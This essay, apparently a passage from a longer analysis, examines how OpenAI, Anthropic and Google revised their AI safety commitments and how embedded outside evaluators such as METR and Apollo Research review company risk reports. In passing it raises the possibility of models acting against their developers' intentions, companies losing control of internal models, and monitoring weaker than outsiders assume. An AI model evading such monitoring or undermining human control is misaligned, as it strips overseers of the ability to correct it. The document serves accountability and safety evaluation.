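OpenAI has changed its release rule at least once and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, gave each model a scorecard of risk levels. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, preserves the framework's release rule: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could not further develop a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards.

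OpenAI's 2025 framework drops the low and medium levels, which the company said had played no part in its work. It measures what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards work, and it allows the release of a High model if the safeguards are good enough. This is a smaller retreat than it looks, since a capable model with strong safeguards could have earned a "medium" under the old rule. The permission to relax safeguards in response to a rival weakened the framework more seriously.

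Anthropic went further when it stopped promising to pause on its own, citing competition from less careful developers. It also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports.

Google has made a similar change outside its frontier policy. After the protests over Project Maven in 2018, it pledged not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it replaced the pledge with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. No model launch depended on the pledge, so this is more a parallel to the predictions than a test of them.

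Against these revisions, there is one plain breach of a promise that competed with training, the failure to provide the computing power promised for superalignment. This supports the prediction. But the prediction also fails if companies usually accept delays and leave the text of their promises unchanged, and they accepted several delays in autumn 2026. OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both companies also reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety.

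The prediction survives because Anthropic had amended its policy repeatedly that year and OpenAI was rewriting its own. A few more autumns like this one, but with stable policies, would overturn the prediction.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

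Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, had an obvious interest in such a pledge, but it also had a good argument for it. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind that year's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

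Anthropic acted on its pledge within weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. It said the company wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

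OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, under a White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

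| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, and selected tests and records |
| Company's control over the report | No veto, but it can require redactions | It can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

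METR is also working with OpenAI and will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models and will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Several of OpenAI's terms are better than they first appear. Transluce takes no payment, can publicly list the access it asked for and didn't get, and will give its unredacted findings to the board's safety committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may have to leave it out but can tell readers that it did.

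The ban on publishing about internal-only models is harder to defend. A company could lose control of a model well before releasing it, and Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model.

Redactions have already limited what the public can learn from the Anthropic arrangement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and listed what it could not discuss. Readers therefore get a valuable second opinion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

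In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that the opinion is independent enough. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has. The October terms, which came out a month after Gyges wrote, don't remove these objections. However, METR's published reviews suggest that it is willing to disagree.

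### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that assessed whether AI could automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It criticised a small survey of Anthropic's staff and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report.

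By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of another risk, that its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". It attributed this mainly to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also gave "low" as its best guess. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

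That difference matters because a reassurance based on models' limited abilities no longer holds once the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

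This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and done before METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Under those older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. The newer terms removed the veto, and the first assessment under them was heavily redacted, probably because the evaluators had seen much more confidential information.

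METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) bears most directly on whether companies classify their own models too leniently. METR, which had extensive access for this review, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

"Plausible" is weaker than saying that Anthropic was wrong, and this is one evaluator's opinion of one company. OpenAI also put a model in its own Critical category in September without a regulator forcing it to. Testing the prediction would take a dozen or so such comparisons. Even those may not overcome Cotra's objection that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

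The outside check also still depends partly on someone asking for it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### Which weakened first, the team or the text?

OpenAI's history fits the prediction about safety teams. It dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, almost a year before it loosened its framework. The disputed report that it had disbanded its preparedness team came in July 2026, a month before it announced the next rewrite. But OpenAI also added a source of influence over safety in May 2024, when it created the board committee that can delay releases.

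Anthropic's history doesn't obviously fit the predictions. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but there is no comparable public account of it dissolving a safety team first. The two companies' histories differ, and without regular figures on staff or computing power, we can't say which pattern is normal.

### The laws and the White House accord

The prediction about laws cannot be tested for another two years. No regulator imposed any of the delays described above, and Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028.

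A voluntary agreement will give an earlier indication. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

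A company could meet the December deadline just by giving existing staff a new title and signing a contract with an auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* shows that the company had lined up four outside organisations by 16 November, although Transluce's six-week assessment won't end until mid-January. Whether assessments like these count as an audit will depend on what the standards require.

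Real implementation would require a safety team with a named head who can hold back a release, and staff who don't lose their jobs or computing power for recommending it. The auditor would need to see models before launch, including those the company uses only internally, and be free to report a broken commitment. The standards would have to be specific enough for the auditor to tell whether a company had met them. A rule that companies keep "appropriate" controls would repeat the Pentagon's difficulty with its own principles, but an auditor could check whether a company monitors a stated share of internal use and publishes the error rate.

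These deadlines allow a forecast before anyone knows the result. If the Pentagon is a good guide, all or nearly all of the six companies will announce their teams and auditors by 31 December, but the January standards will be late or too vague for an auditor to fail any company under them.
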